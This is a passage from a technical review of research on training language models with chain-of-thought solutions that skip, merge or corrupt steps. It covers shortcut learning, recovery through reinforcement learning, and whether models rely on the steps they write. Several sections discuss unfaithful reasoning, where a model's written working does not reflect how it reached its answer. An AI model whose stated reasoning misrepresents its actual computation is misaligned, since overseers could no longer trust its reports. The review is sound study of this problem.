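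Another experiment raises doubts about how precise these averages are. The researchers removed the added steps from the beginning, middle or end of solutions in turn and retrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On NuminaMath, removing the middle steps lowered the score by 3.41 points, and removing the end steps lowered it by 3.04. But the end steps made up only 2% of the additions, so they are unlikely to have produced nine-tenths of the total gain of 3.39 points. More likely, scores vary by a few points from one training run to another, and the tables don't report that variation. Gains of one or two points are therefore weak evidence, although repair did improve the average in all four combinations of model and data.

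A fairer test would have the same model add the same amount of text to every solution. The added text would fill in missing steps in half of the solutions and could restate an existing step in the other half.

### Steps that a solution can spare

Some solutions contain steps they don't need. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, researchers randomly deleted 10%, 20% or 30% of the steps from two models' long reasoning and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the rest. Accuracy fell much more with reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, than with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. With 20% of DeepSeek-R1's steps deleted, the score on one set of contest problems even rose by 5% in relative terms.

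The researchers conclude that much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is redundant. That makes sense because the model often switches approaches, and deleting part of an abandoned attempt needn't break the solution. The 5% rise is small enough to be chance, but the difference between the two sources held at all three deletion rates. The share of missing steps is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which depends more on whether later steps rely on the missing ones.

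### Complete copies, valid gaps and answer checks

Several things differ between the favourable results and the unfavourable ones.

| Experiment | Source of the gaps | Complete solution to every problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, mixed | the model, after valid examples on some tasks | yes | accuracy on harder problems mostly rose |
| Liu and colleagues, skipped-only | the model | no | small losses on familiar and slightly harder problems |
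| *Beyond In-Distribution Success* | chance | no | OOD accuracy fell when half or more of the steps were missing |
| *Mind the Gap*, deletion | chance | no | accuracy on familiar problems fell |
| *Mind the Gap*, repair | human authors | no | filling the gaps raised accuracy |

The most visible difference is that none of the random-deletion experiments kept a complete version of each problem alongside the shortened one, so they don't test the mixture that Liu and colleagues defend.

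But whether the remaining steps are valid seems to matter more than whether the training data includes complete copies, although the evidence comes from different models and tasks. Liu and colleagues' skipped-only model was trained without complete copies, yet it lost less than one point on familiar algebra problems while writing about 40% fewer steps. In MetaMathQA, deleting a single random line from each solution lowered the score by about five points. In algebra, the line after a skip still follows from the line before it, using only information on the page, whereas a random deletion can remove the only line that introduces a number.

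We can't distinguish these cases by checking the final answer. The solutions in the MetaMathQA experiment kept their final lines, so nearly all of them would have passed the check that Liu and colleagues used. That check is useful when a model does the skipping itself, because reaching the right answer is some evidence that the model can manage without the skipped steps. If someone deletes lines from a finished solution, the right answer remains whether or not any model could have reached it from the lines that are left.

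Checking for wrong steps does help. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) finds that models still generalise after training on chains with some wrong steps, but less well as the share of wrong steps grows. In *Mind the Gap*, keeping only solutions with correct answers raised average accuracy from 55.23% to 60.44%, a larger gain than from repairing the unfiltered solutions. Repairing the filtered solutions added another 1.37 percentage points. However, the filtered set could also contain up to four solutions per problem, so its advantage may be partly due to having more data.

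None of these experiments varies complete copies, validity and answer checking one at a time. Liu and colleagues came closest when they removed the complete solutions, but that also made the training set smaller. The most informative missing experiment would add complete copies to randomly shortened solutions while keeping the total number of examples fixed. If accuracy recovered, complete copies could make up for arbitrary gaps; otherwise, the safety of Liu and colleagues' mixture would depend on the quality of its skips.

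## Can a model recover steps it was never shown?

Unlike random deletion, merging operations in the same way every time prevents a model from ever seeing one operation on its own. Matsutani and colleagues tested whether a model fine-tuned on such data can still do a single operation when a problem requires it.

### One calculation in three formats

Their problems are chains of small facts. For example, the number of chairs might be one less than the number of harps, which is twice the number of cats. The facts come in random order, mixed with irrelevant ones, and the model has to find the last quantity in the chain. Each fact supplies one operation, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23.

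Suppose a chain starts at 2 and its operations are multiply by 4, add 3, multiply by 4 and subtract 2. The table shows the working in each format, where g is the number of operations per written step.

| Format | Written steps |
|---|---|
| Explicit (g = 1) | 2 × 4 = 8; 8 + 3 = 11; 11 × 4 = 21; 21 − 2 = 19 |
| Composed, g = 2 | 2 × 4 + 3 = 11; 11 × 4 − 2 = 19 |
| Implicit, g = 2 | 8 + 3 = 11; 21 − 2 = 19 |
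| Composed, g = 4 | (2 × 4 + 3) × 4 − 2 = 19 |
| Implicit, g = 4 | 21 − 2 = 19 |

The explicit format gives the complete solution. The composed format lists every operation, while the implicit format keeps only the last operation in each group. To write the 8 in an implicit solution, the model has to find the question's instruction to multiply by 4 and carry it out without writing that step down.

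At g = 2, though, the implicit format still contains the values 8 and 21, as inputs to the operations it shows. The model writes a number after every operation, as in a complete solution, whereas in the composed format it has to do two operations before writing a result. The implicit format is harder for a reader to follow at g = 2, but it may require less unwritten calculation. This advantage shrinks at g = 4, because the 8 and the 11 disappear as well.

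### Coarser steps need more data

Matsutani and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) and three Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion). The training problems had 8, 16 or 24 operations. They trained each model on up to 768,000 solutions, all in the same format, and used each solution once. The tests used 336 problems at each of ten evenly spaced lengths, from 32 to 104 operations.

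At every model size and in both compressed formats, a larger g meant the model needed more training to reach the same accuracy on these longer problems.

Counting the possible steps suggests why. In the examples that Matsutani and colleagues give, the constants run from 1 to 4. With three kinds of operation, that makes 12 operations, which can apply to any of 23 values:

- single operations: 23 × 12 = 276
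- pairs: 23 × 12² = 3,312
- groups of four: 23 × 12⁴ = 476,928

The smallest training set had 6,000 solutions with 16 operations on average, so at g = 4 it contained about 24,000 groups, at most 5% of the possible ones. A model would need to see every possible group if it learned each one as a single unit, but not if it did the operations inside a group one after another.

Since each solution appeared only once, this experiment doesn't show whether coarse steps need more varied data or just more training. To separate the two, Matsutani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B either once on 384,000 different solutions or 64 times on 6,000 solutions, with 8,000 updates in both cases. Switching from repeated to fresh solutions gave a larger relative gain in the compressed formats than in the explicit one.

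Matsutani and colleagues also compared 64 training passes through the 6,000 solutions with a single pass. The extra passes raised accuracy on long problems when the solutions were composed, but lowered it when they were implicit. They suggest that implicit solutions may lead a model to memorise, or to overfit to the lengths in its training data. This is plausible, because an implicit solution doesn't show which instruction produced the 8, and a model trained on the same problem 64 times can memorise the number instead of computing it.

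Memorising individual solutions is a similar danger to learning a shortcut, although a shortcut would also work on new problems of familiar lengths. The danger is a practical one because anyone with a small training set will be tempted to train on it many times.

Writing out every operation doesn't guarantee success on longer problems either. Matsutani and colleagues also tried a hierarchical format, which splits the chain into chunks, works out a formula for each and then combines the formulas. Models trained this way on 8 and 16 operations failed on problems with 32, 64 or 128. Models that worked straight through the chain, forwards or backwards, succeeded on the longer problems, although working backwards took more data.

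### Even and odd numbers of operations

The main tests used only lengths divisible by eight, so a model trained on pairs or groups of four never had an operation left over. Matsutani and colleagues then tested the two 3-billion-parameter models on every length from 25 to 104, after fine-tuning on 384,000 compressed solutions.

A model trained at g = 2 can solve a 26-operation problem in 13 pairs. A 25-operation problem takes 12 pairs with one operation left over, but the training data contained no single-operation steps. In both compressed formats, the models solved problems with an even number of operations but scored near chance (1 in 23) when the number was odd.

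Length can't explain this, because the odd and even problems covered the same range of lengths. Ignorance of arithmetic is also unlikely to be the cause, since a pretrained model of this size can surely add 2 to 10. Fine-tuning had taught it to write operations in pairs, and it failed when a problem didn't fit that pattern.

The models could have solved problems with an odd number of operations and still done two operations per step by pairing the last operation with "× 1", which doesn't change the result. Fine-tuning on pairs evidently didn't lead either model to do this reliably.

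Whether this counts as a shortcut depends partly on the definition. Like a shortcut, the rule "take the operations two at a time" works at every training length but fails at half of the other lengths. However, the model does carry out both operations in each pair. It has learned a valid way to combine steps, but not the single step needed when one operation is left over. The same thing could happen with addition two columns at a time, where a five-digit sum leaves one column over.

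Matsutani and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cannot teach a model to use smaller steps than those in its training data. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two models of about the same size on one artificial task. The training data also contained no problems with an odd number of operations. A few nine-operation solutions, each working through four pairs of operations and then the last operation alone, might have been enough to prevent the failure.

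### What reinforcement learning changed

Matsutani and colleagues next used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on its own attempts and rewards those that reach the correct final answer, without supplying the steps. In the version they used, GRPO, the model writes eight attempts at each problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable.

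Models fine-tuned at g = 2 were given problems with 9, 11, 13 or 15 operations. They then learned to solve problems with odd numbers of operations from 25 to 103, almost all of which they had got wrong before. They did this without seeing any worked solutions of the kind missing from their fine-tuning.

This training can only start if some attempts succeed. A model that guessed at random among 23 answers would get at least one of eight attempts right about 30% of the time, since 1 − (22/23)⁸ ≈ 0.30, so some of the early rewards may have gone to lucky guesses. Continued training should still favour a correct method, because it succeeds nearly every time, while guessing rarely succeeds twice in a row.

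The models' responses became much longer when the rewards began to improve, then shortened as training stabilized. When Matsutani and colleagues used problems with 10, 12 or 14 operations instead, the length stayed nearly constant. They think that models given an odd number of operations first split the pairs into single operations, then went back to pairs and handled only the leftover operation singly. Response length alone can't confirm that the models first split the pairs, because a response can also grow through repetition or irrelevant steps.

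The finished solutions support the second half, with one exception. On a 25-operation problem, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on composed solutions, wrote 12 pairs and then 10 + 2 = 12. Llama-3.2-3B wrote the same 12 pairs but used the padding trick to end with 10 × 1 + 2 = 12. The trick is correct for every input, so Llama had handled the leftover operation, but it still hadn't written a step with only one operation.

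Models trained on implicit solutions needed fewer updates before their rewards began to rise. Matsutani and colleagues think the composed format constrains a model more strongly. One simple reason is that an implicit step shows just one operation, as in 21 − 2 = 19, and at g = 2 the model has already practised writing the result of each operation separately. To handle a remainder, it only has to use the previous result directly instead of doing an unwritten operation first.

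These experiments don't show that RLVR can do something that SFT can't, because the models practised on odd-length problems only during RLVR. The difference may come from the problems as much as from the training method. Matsutani and colleagues also report the size of the initial fine-tuning set as 384,000 solutions in the main text but 24,000 in an appendix. Since the models recovered, fine-tuning on pairs most likely left their ability to do one operation intact but gave them no incentive to use it.

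### Would complete solutions supply the missing step?

Training on a mixture of complete and composed solutions should give the model the step it lacked on odd-length problems, because the mixture would contain single operations as well as pairs. Matsutani and colleagues didn't test this inference, since they trained each model on one format at one granularity.

Seeing both kinds of step might not be enough. Suppose half of the solutions use only single operations and the other half use only pairs, so no solution switches between them. With 25 operations, the model could safely write all of them singly, but if it started in pairs, it would have to switch to finish with a single operation, which it had never seen done. To choose the right format at the start, it would have to work out whether the number of operations was odd from a question with shuffled facts and irrelevant details.

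Liu and colleagues' data is more helpful here because it mixes steps of different sizes in the same solution. A solution that skips one step out of four still has ordinary steps around the gap, and their hand-made addition examples put a two-column step next to single-column ones. This mix may help explain why even their skipped-only model did well on the slightly harder algebra problems.

A direct test would compare models trained only on solutions that do two operations per step, on a mix of all-single and all-pair solutions, and on solutions that change step size partway through. If the number of solutions and the problem lengths were the same in each case, accuracy on odd-length problems would show whether a model only needs examples of single operations or must also see the switch within a solution.

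### Removing steps gradually

Researchers can also train a model on complete solutions first and shortened ones later. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) start with complete solutions, then remove a few tokens at a time from the beginning of the working as training continues. By the end, the model has to go straight from the question to the answer.

For 12 × 34, the working consists of 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. The model writes digits in reverse order, so it first learns to write "8 4 + 0 6 3" before the answer, "8 0 4". Training then drops the 8, then the 4, then the plus sign, and so on until no working remains. If the working has m tokens, z₁ to zₘ, and s of them are gone, training minimises

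−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x),

where x is the question and y is the answer.

With this method, GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) multiplied pairs of nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. It scored 0% when trained on answers alone. The complete working has 246 tokens, too many for the model's 12 layers to handle at one step per layer, so the model must have learned to do many steps in parallel.

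Results were weaker on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. After training that gradually removed the written steps, Mistral 7B solved 51% without writing any, compared with 38% after training on answers alone and 68% when it wrote the steps. For Phi-3 3.8B, the figures were 31%, 28% and 74%, so gradual removal recovered very little of the benefit of written steps.

The steps also have to be removed gradually. Deng and colleagues normally removed eight tokens per pass through the data, and training failed on seven-digit multiplication when they removed 16. Even at the slower rate, one run on nine-digit numbers succeeded while another, differing only in its random seed, failed. Removing more tokens than scheduled about 2% of the time helped, which gave the model early practice at the next stage. This mixed a few shorter solutions with the longer ones, but the complete solutions still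 disappeared.

How quickly steps can be removed probably depends on the task. In their proof for parity, Huang and colleagues remove a whole level of the calculation at a time, starting with all the products of two bits. The number of stages therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of relevant bits. They also replace the removed steps with blank tokens, so the network keeps the extra positions for calculation.

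Deng and colleagues tested multiplication on numbers with as many digits as those in training, so their results can't rule out a shortcut. More recent work suggests that gradual removal often does produce one. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained small transformers to keep a running total and give its remainder after division by a fixed number n:

qₜ₊₁ = (qₜ + σₜ₊₁) mod n,

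where q is the current total and σ is the next input. Their out-of-distribution (OOD) problems were not longer. They used inputs with unusually high or low sums.

Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with 30 seeds per setting. Networks trained on complete solutions did well on both familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) problems, while those trained on answers alone learned neither. When the researchers gradually removed steps from the training solutions, many networks reached perfect accuracy on familiar problems without writing any steps, but far fewer reached 95% on OOD problems. In the two runs they show in detail, OOD accuracy fell steadily as they removed more steps.

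This could be the weakness that Liu, Ash and colleagues described for parity. A network that adds up all its inputs and looks up the answer may never learn the answer for totals that are rare in training. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the networks struggle for a similar reason. They found that even a one-layer network could learn to answer without steps, and it couldn't have done so by going through the inputs one by one.

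The networks passed the in-distribution test but failed the out-of-distribution one, and the gap widened as more steps were removed. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than the failure on odd numbers of operations. But these were small networks trained from scratch, and by the end they wrote no steps.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer network can learn parity from complete solutions and still give the right answer for every input after the steps are removed one at a time. The rule for telling odd from even is built into this network. Tsilivis and colleagues think real networks do worse on unusual inputs mainly because they have to learn that rule from examples.

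### Keeping every length in the data

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained networks on a single mixture of examples instead of the gradual schedule. Each example showed between none and all of the intermediate states, with every length equally common, and included a hint about how long the answer should be. The resulting networks could answer directly or write out the full working, depending on the hint.

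When these networks wrote the full working, they did better on out-of-distribution problems than networks that had gone through gradual removal. This supports keeping complete solutions in the training data, because they preserve a method that still works on unusual inputs. It doesn't establish that they make the short answers any safer, because the improvement came when a hint prompted the network to write every step. Liu and colleagues' final models had no such instruction, so they had to choose how much of the working to write on a hard problem.

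## Does the model use the steps it writes?

Given 5 × 7 − 3, a model might write 35 − 3 and then 32. It may have subtracted 3 from the 35 it had just written, or it may have worked out the whole expression internally without using the written step. Both cases produce the same text and the same score on any accuracy test.

Writing out every step may not prevent a model from using shortcuts. If its answer doesn't depend on those steps, the model can get them all right and still take its answer from a rule that fails on harder problems.

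### Right answers after wrong steps

One simple check is to look for correct answers that follow invalid working. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports this check for models trained on correct solutions to computer-generated school mathematics problems. Among the problems with the fewest operations, 20 of the 4,047 correct answers (0.5%) came with invalid working. The share rose to 7.5% in a middle group and to 31.6% among the problems with the most operations. Some of these cases may be harmless, since the mistake can be in a step the answer didn't need. But training on correct solutions evidently doesn't guarantee that answers to hard problems follow from the written steps.

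On some tasks, the content of the steps hardly matters. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), researchers trained models on maze problems paired with reasoning from unrelated problems. None of the reasoning these models wrote was valid, but they did at least as well as models trained on correct reasoning and much better than models trained on solutions alone. The same method failed on school mathematics. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports that on problems with 15 operations, models trained on reasoning from other problems were 20% accurate, while models trained without reasoning were 25% accurate.

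This kind of check can reveal a mismatch between the steps and the answer, but when the steps are right, it can't show whether the model used them. To test that, researchers have to change the steps.

### Changing a step and watching the answer

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes early experiments in which researchers altered a model's chain of thought, for instance by inserting mistakes, and checked whether its answer changed. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) applies related tests to fine-tuned models. One test replaces steps with meaningless filler. If the final answer stays the same, the reasoning from that point on counts as unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

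However, a model may use a step even if its answer stays the same when that step is removed. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or altering a single step usually had no meaningful effect. It attributes this to long chains of thought often repeating information, so a model can recover what it needs from another step.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, avoid this problem with a task that has only one intermediate step. They trained small transformers from scratch on chains of the form

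a × b − c → d − c → answer,

where d is the product of a and b, and every result is the remainder after division by 97. Some questions have a plus sign in place of the minus.

They define two extreme ways to produce the answer. In stepwise reasoning, the answer depends only on the written step, whatever the question was. In skip-step reasoning, it depends only on the question, whatever the written step was. If f̂(e₁, e₂) is the model's answer given the question e₁ and the written step e₂, then

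- stepwise: f̂(e₁, e₂) = the value of e₂
- skip-step: f̂(e₁, e₂) = the value of e₁

for every combination of e₁ and e₂, including combinations that contradict each other. When the two agree, as they do in any correct solution, both rules give the same answer.

Wang and colleagues tell the rules apart by replacing d with a random number and counting how often the model's most probable answer stays the same. If they change 35 − 3 to 60 − 3 in the example above, a stepwise model answers 57, while a skip-step model still answers 32. A perfect skip-step model would always keep its answer, but a perfect stepwise model would keep it only when the random number equals the original d, about 1% of the time.

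### Complete solutions with wrong steps

Wang and colleagues' training data includes every step, but some steps are wrong. With probability ε₁, they replace a or b in the question with a random number, and with probability ε₂, they replace d in the written step. They leave the final answer unchanged, so a corrupted example might read 5 × 7 − 3 → 60 − 3 → 32.

Without noise, both rules fit the training data perfectly, and the models learned the stepwise one. They also learned it at low noise levels. But at each level of noise in the questions, the models switched sharply to skip-step reasoning once noise in the steps passed a threshold. With 1% of questions corrupted, that threshold was between 1% and 10% of steps.

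A model that relies on the written step is wrong whenever the step is, which is a fraction ε₂ of the time, whereas one that relies on the question is wrong at most a fraction ε₁ of the time. Training therefore favours switching to the question and ignoring the steps once the steps are much less reliable than the questions.

The models didn't switch as soon as the steps became slightly less reliable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, models' tendency to learn simple rules before complicated ones. Computing d − c takes one operation, while computing a × b − c takes two. With questions that need three operations, such as (a + b) × c − d, it took more noise in the steps to make the models switch, as this explanation predicts.

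They also ruled out that the models simply use whichever expression is closest to the answer. In another experiment, they put d − c first and a × b − c between it and the answer, and the models still relied on d − c.

These results may apply to self-generated skipping. Liu and colleagues' filter checked only final answers, so their data could contain wrong steps followed by right answers, as Wang and colleagues' noisy data does. Skipping may also weaken the simplicity bias that favours written steps, because computing from a merged step is harder and so has less advantage over computing from the question. There is no direct evidence of either effect in pretrained models, and the complete solutions in Liu and colleagues' mixture should have kept the overall share of wrong steps down.

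Skip-step reasoning isn't necessarily a shortcut in the sense used here. Wang and colleagues' skip-step models carry out both operations internally and answer nearly every question correctly, so they have learned something close to a valid abbreviation. But if a model works from the question instead of its written steps, and the problem is too long for it to solve internally, it must guess or use an easier rule, even if the written steps are perfect.

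### How the reasoning changes during training

With noise in 1% of questions and 10% of steps, the models went through four phases.

1. Within the first 1,000 updates, the model learned where to put the operators and arrows.
2. It then answered from the written step and was right about 90% of the time.
3. Next, it used both the question and the step. If they gave the same result, it answered with that result. If they disagreed, it spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers. Accuracy didn't improve.
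4. Finally, it answered from the question and was right about 99% of the time.

Accuracy was highest when the model had stopped using the step it wrote. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the model's reasoning improved in the last phase.

Wang and colleagues interpret the third phase as an early form of self-checking, because the model's internal values differed most between consistent and contradictory chains at that point. The replacement test can't reliably distinguish this phase from stepwise reasoning, because a model that becomes uncertain when d contradicts the question will usually change its most probable answer, just as a stepwise model does. A low rate of unchanged answers therefore doesn't prove that the model is purely stepwise, though a high rate is good evidence of skip-step reasoning on this task. To separate the phases, Wang and colleagues had to compare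 the model's full set of probabilities with what each rule would predict.

Not every model reached the fourth phase. With 10% noise in both the questions and the steps, training ended in the third. The model had not found the best solution, because an ideal predictor at these noise levels would divide its probability about equally between the two candidate answers when they disagree. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model was stuck. With 10% noise in the questions and 1% in the steps, the model stayed with stepwise reasoning. Changing only the random seed could change the timing of each phase and even which phase came last.

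Wang and colleagues warn that prolonged supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may encourage skip-step reasoning. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) suggests the opposite. Its models gave right answers after wrong steps for a period, but their steps and answers agreed late in training. The two claims may be compatible, because longer training makes a model better at using whatever predicts the answer. The model comes to rely more on the written steps if they are reliable and more on the question if they aren't.

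Wang and colleagues also looked for shortcuts using chains of the form (a − b) × c → d × c → answer, with remainders after division by 38. They separately tested problems where c is 0, 2 or 19, because these values restrict the possible answers, and concluded that models skip the step more often on them. The evidence for this is weak because even a model that uses d would often keep its answer when d is replaced. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is. If c is 19, the answer depends only on whether d is odd or even, so half of all replacements leave it unchanged. If the three values were equally common, a model that always calculated the answer from d would keep its answer about 52% of the time on these problems, compared with about 3% for most other values of c. Such a model would also reach the right answer after a wrong d more often on these problems, so a higher rate of these doesn't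 establish that models skip the step either.

### States skipped at random

Wang and colleagues' models learned not to use a step they wrote. Models can also perform steps without writing them. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for such unwritten steps inside small transformers.

One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks was multiplying elements of A₅, a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects that He and colleagues also used. A complete solution gives the running product, or state, after every element. Zhang and colleagues left out each intermediate state with a fixed probability and always kept the final one.

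They then used probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal values. Just before the model wrote its next state, the probes could identify that state and the two after it. The probes could read the first of these states in earlier layers than the second, and the second in earlier layers than the third.

This order suggests that the model computed the states one after another. To check, Zhang and colleagues suppressed the information about the next state, and the probe's accuracy in reading the state after it fell almost to zero. A model that jumped straight to the second state would not have needed the first, so the network apparently still computed the skipped step. This resembles what Blessing and Anderson call overt skipping, where a person stops writing a step but still does it mentally.

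Random gaps therefore don't necessarily teach a shortcut. By contrast, the networks in He and colleagues' study stayed at chance on this kind of multiplication when the gaps were regular. Random skipping leaves many single steps in the data, which may have made the one-step rule easier to learn, but the two studies also differed in other ways. The evidence from suppression is also limited, because it concerns what a probe could read and not the answer the model then wrote.

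In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave models a wrong previous state. A model trained on correct chains found the right next state only 1.7% of the time, as one would expect if it was using what it had written. A model trained on chains that contained such errors got 89.6% right. Blocking retrieval from an earlier position made the correct next state almost unreadable, which shows that this model was using information from there. Like Wang and colleagues' models, it had learned to rely less on written steps after training on unreliable ones, but here that helped it recover from mistakes.

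In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer with written states on sequences of up to 20 elements. It got 99% of 20-element sequences entirely right, but only 87% of those with 22 elements, 24% of those with 24 and none of those with 30. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a fixed-size memory at each step, got every sequence right at all these lengths. Zhang and colleagues don't say that this transformer had learned from chains with skipped steps, so its failure isn't evidence against skipping. But it means that finding the right states inside a network at familiar lengths doesn't guarantee that the procedure will work at longer ones.

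### Shortcuts in complete solutions

A model can also depend on its written working and still use a shortcut. The planted signals in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* are the clearest example. One design starts with a calculation whose result is z. The model has to raise z to the fourth power, add another number y, and keep the last digit. In training, the researchers always choose

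y = (z − z⁴) mod 10,

so the answer is always z. If z is 3, then z⁴ ends in 1, y is 2 and the answer is 3. A model could do the calculation, or it could find z in the working and copy it. The test problems use a different y. If y is 5, the correct answer is 6, but a model that copies will still answer 3.

The table covers all six designs, each with 300 familiar and 300 out-of-distribution (OOD) problems. The last column is for recursive models, which solve each part of a problem in a separate context and so don't have access to the signal.

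| Signal that matches the answer in training | Familiar | OOD | Followed signal on OOD | OOD, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier result to copy | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| A number from a discarded calculation | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Last digit of the sum of the first three results | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Last digit of the sum of the last three results | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
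| Last digit of a sum of positions where a result is 0 | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer's position is even or odd | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

These solutions included every step, and the recursive models did well on the same OOD problems, so neither missing steps nor the difficulty of the problems explains the failures.

The study explains the result through description length, the number of bits needed to specify a rule. It defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the correct one on all the training data but has a shorter description. Suppose the task is to recognise a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, and the training set contains every string of up to four characters. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a list of those two strings may be shorter than the general rule. A learner that prefers short descriptions would then choose the list and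 reject 000111. The preference for simple rules kept models using the written step in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but here it leads them away from the intended calculation because the full working contains something easier to use.

Replacing steps wouldn't expose the copying model as a skip-step reasoner. The model takes its answer from the z in its working, so changing that z would presumably change the answer too. This kind of intervention can show that an answer depends on the text, but the model may be depending on it in the wrong way.

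In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) found that extra supervision inside a neural network can have a similar effect. The model has to decide whether a path of links leads from one point to another. It writes no steps and instead applies the same layer repeatedly. Each application can pass information along only one link, so a path of 12 links needs at least 12 applications.

Chen compared training on the final output alone with training that also scored the output after every application. If the loss after application t is Lₜ, and the model makes T applications, training minimises

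(1 − α) L_T + (α/T)(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T).

With α = 0, only the final output counts. With α = 1, every output counts equally. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | 12 links, after one application | 10 links, enough applications | Training accuracy, average over applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output only (α = 0) | 50.0% | 84% | 87.6% |
| Some weight on every output (α = 0.1) | 69.4% | 50% | 94.1% |
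| Equal weight on every output (α = 1) | 65.4% | 51% | 96.9% |

After one application, the model can't determine whether a path of 12 links exists, so it should score about 50% by guessing. The higher scores in the first column must come from some statistical clue. Chen didn't identify the clue, but suggests it could be the density of links or the number of links at the starting point. The models that used it looked better than the other model during training, but never learned to follow paths of 10 links, even with enough applications to do so.

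Chen's result isn't evidence against training on complete solutions, because the extra supervision trained the model to output the final answer at every stage, including stages where it couldn't yet have computed it. A complete solution gives the correct intermediate value at those stages instead. If anything, Chen's extra supervision resembles training on solutions with missing steps.

### Larger models and their written steps

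Most of the detailed evidence above comes from small networks trained for the purpose. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested 25 existing open-weight models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models had to keep track of four letters in four boxes through 2 to 24 swaps, writing the full arrangement after each swap.

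Xin edited one of these arrangements and let the model continue. For example, Xin might change the boxes' contents from B, A, C, D to D, A, C, B. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4, a model that uses the written arrangement will write D, A, B, C, while one that goes back to the question will write B, A, D, C. The edited arrangement is always a possible one, so the model can detect the edit only by working through the earlier swaps again.

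The table shows results for the Qwen3 models that had post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. "Steps correct" is the share of problems where the model's original working was correct up to the point of the edit.

| Size | Steps correct | Two swaps, no written steps | Followed the edit | Followed the edit when own steps were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.5% | 8.7% | 17.8% | 43.5% |
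| 1.7B | 93.4% | 23.3% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| 4B | 96.2% | 46.3% | 91.3% | 91.2% |
| 8B | 88.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 14B | 99.9% | 58.3% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Larger models followed the edit more often, and the same was true in the Gemma and Llama families. Most of this trend reflects ability, since a model that can't track the boxes can't continue correctly from an edited arrangement either. Across all 25 models, the correlation between following edits and getting the steps right was 0.99. But the trend with size remained when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct. Models returned to the true arrangement at most 6% of the time, so those that failed to follow an edit had mostly made some other mistake.

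The models needed their written steps for this task. Without them, the models that could track the boxes averaged 4.1% accuracy on problems with four or more swaps, no better than guessing among the 24 possible arrangements. On problems with two swaps, accuracy without written steps rose with model size. Xin expects models to eventually rely less on written steps for problems this short, because larger models can solve them internally.

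Greater capacity seems to make a model better at using written steps when a task requires them and at skipping them otherwise. This would fit Wang and colleagues' results, in which a five-layer network moved to skip-step reasoning much sooner than a three-layer one on a task that needs only two operations. It would also help explain why, as Xin notes, earlier researchers often found that larger models depended less on their chains of thought.

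Xin compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 and found differences of less than three percentage points from 4 billion parameters upward. This doesn't tell us what fine-tuning on skipped steps would do, since Xin trained no models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) comes a little closer by comparing a model after SFT with the same model after all of its post-training. Researchers gave both models a complete but wrong chain of thought on ten problems that both could answer without supplied reasoning. The SFT model gave the chain's wrong answer on all ten problems, and the fully trained model did so on seven. Ten problems are too few to establish a difference between the models, and copying an answer from a finished chain may be easy. Still, the supplied reasoning clearly affected both models.

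Liu and colleagues' addition task probably includes some sums that a pretrained model can do internally, perhaps those with three-digit numbers, and others that need written steps, perhaps those with seven-digit numbers. Changing a carry in the steps written by their mixed-data models would show whether the later digits depend on it. The test would have to include long sums, because a model could get short ones right without using its written steps.

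## Do the results hold on ordinary mathematics?

Mixed data raised accuracy on artificial algebra, addition and turning tasks, where every skip can follow a fixed rule. Word problems are less regular, because the solver also has to work out which operations to use. Liu and colleagues tried their method on one set of word problems, GSM8K, but it did not improve accuracy on longer problems.

### Skipping steps on GSM8K

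They trained on the 6,235 GSM8K problems whose official solutions take at most four steps, and treated longer problems as out-of-distribution (OOD). GSM8K's training and test sets both contain longer problems, so there are two OOD scores.

| Round | Up to 4 steps (1,094 problems) | Longer, test part (225) | Longer, training part (1,238) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-only | 79.89% | 61.33% | 63.33% |
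| 1 | 78.06% | 59.56% | 64.62% |
| 2 | 78.52% | 57.78% | 63.33% |
| 3 | 79.16% | 52.44% | 63.57% |
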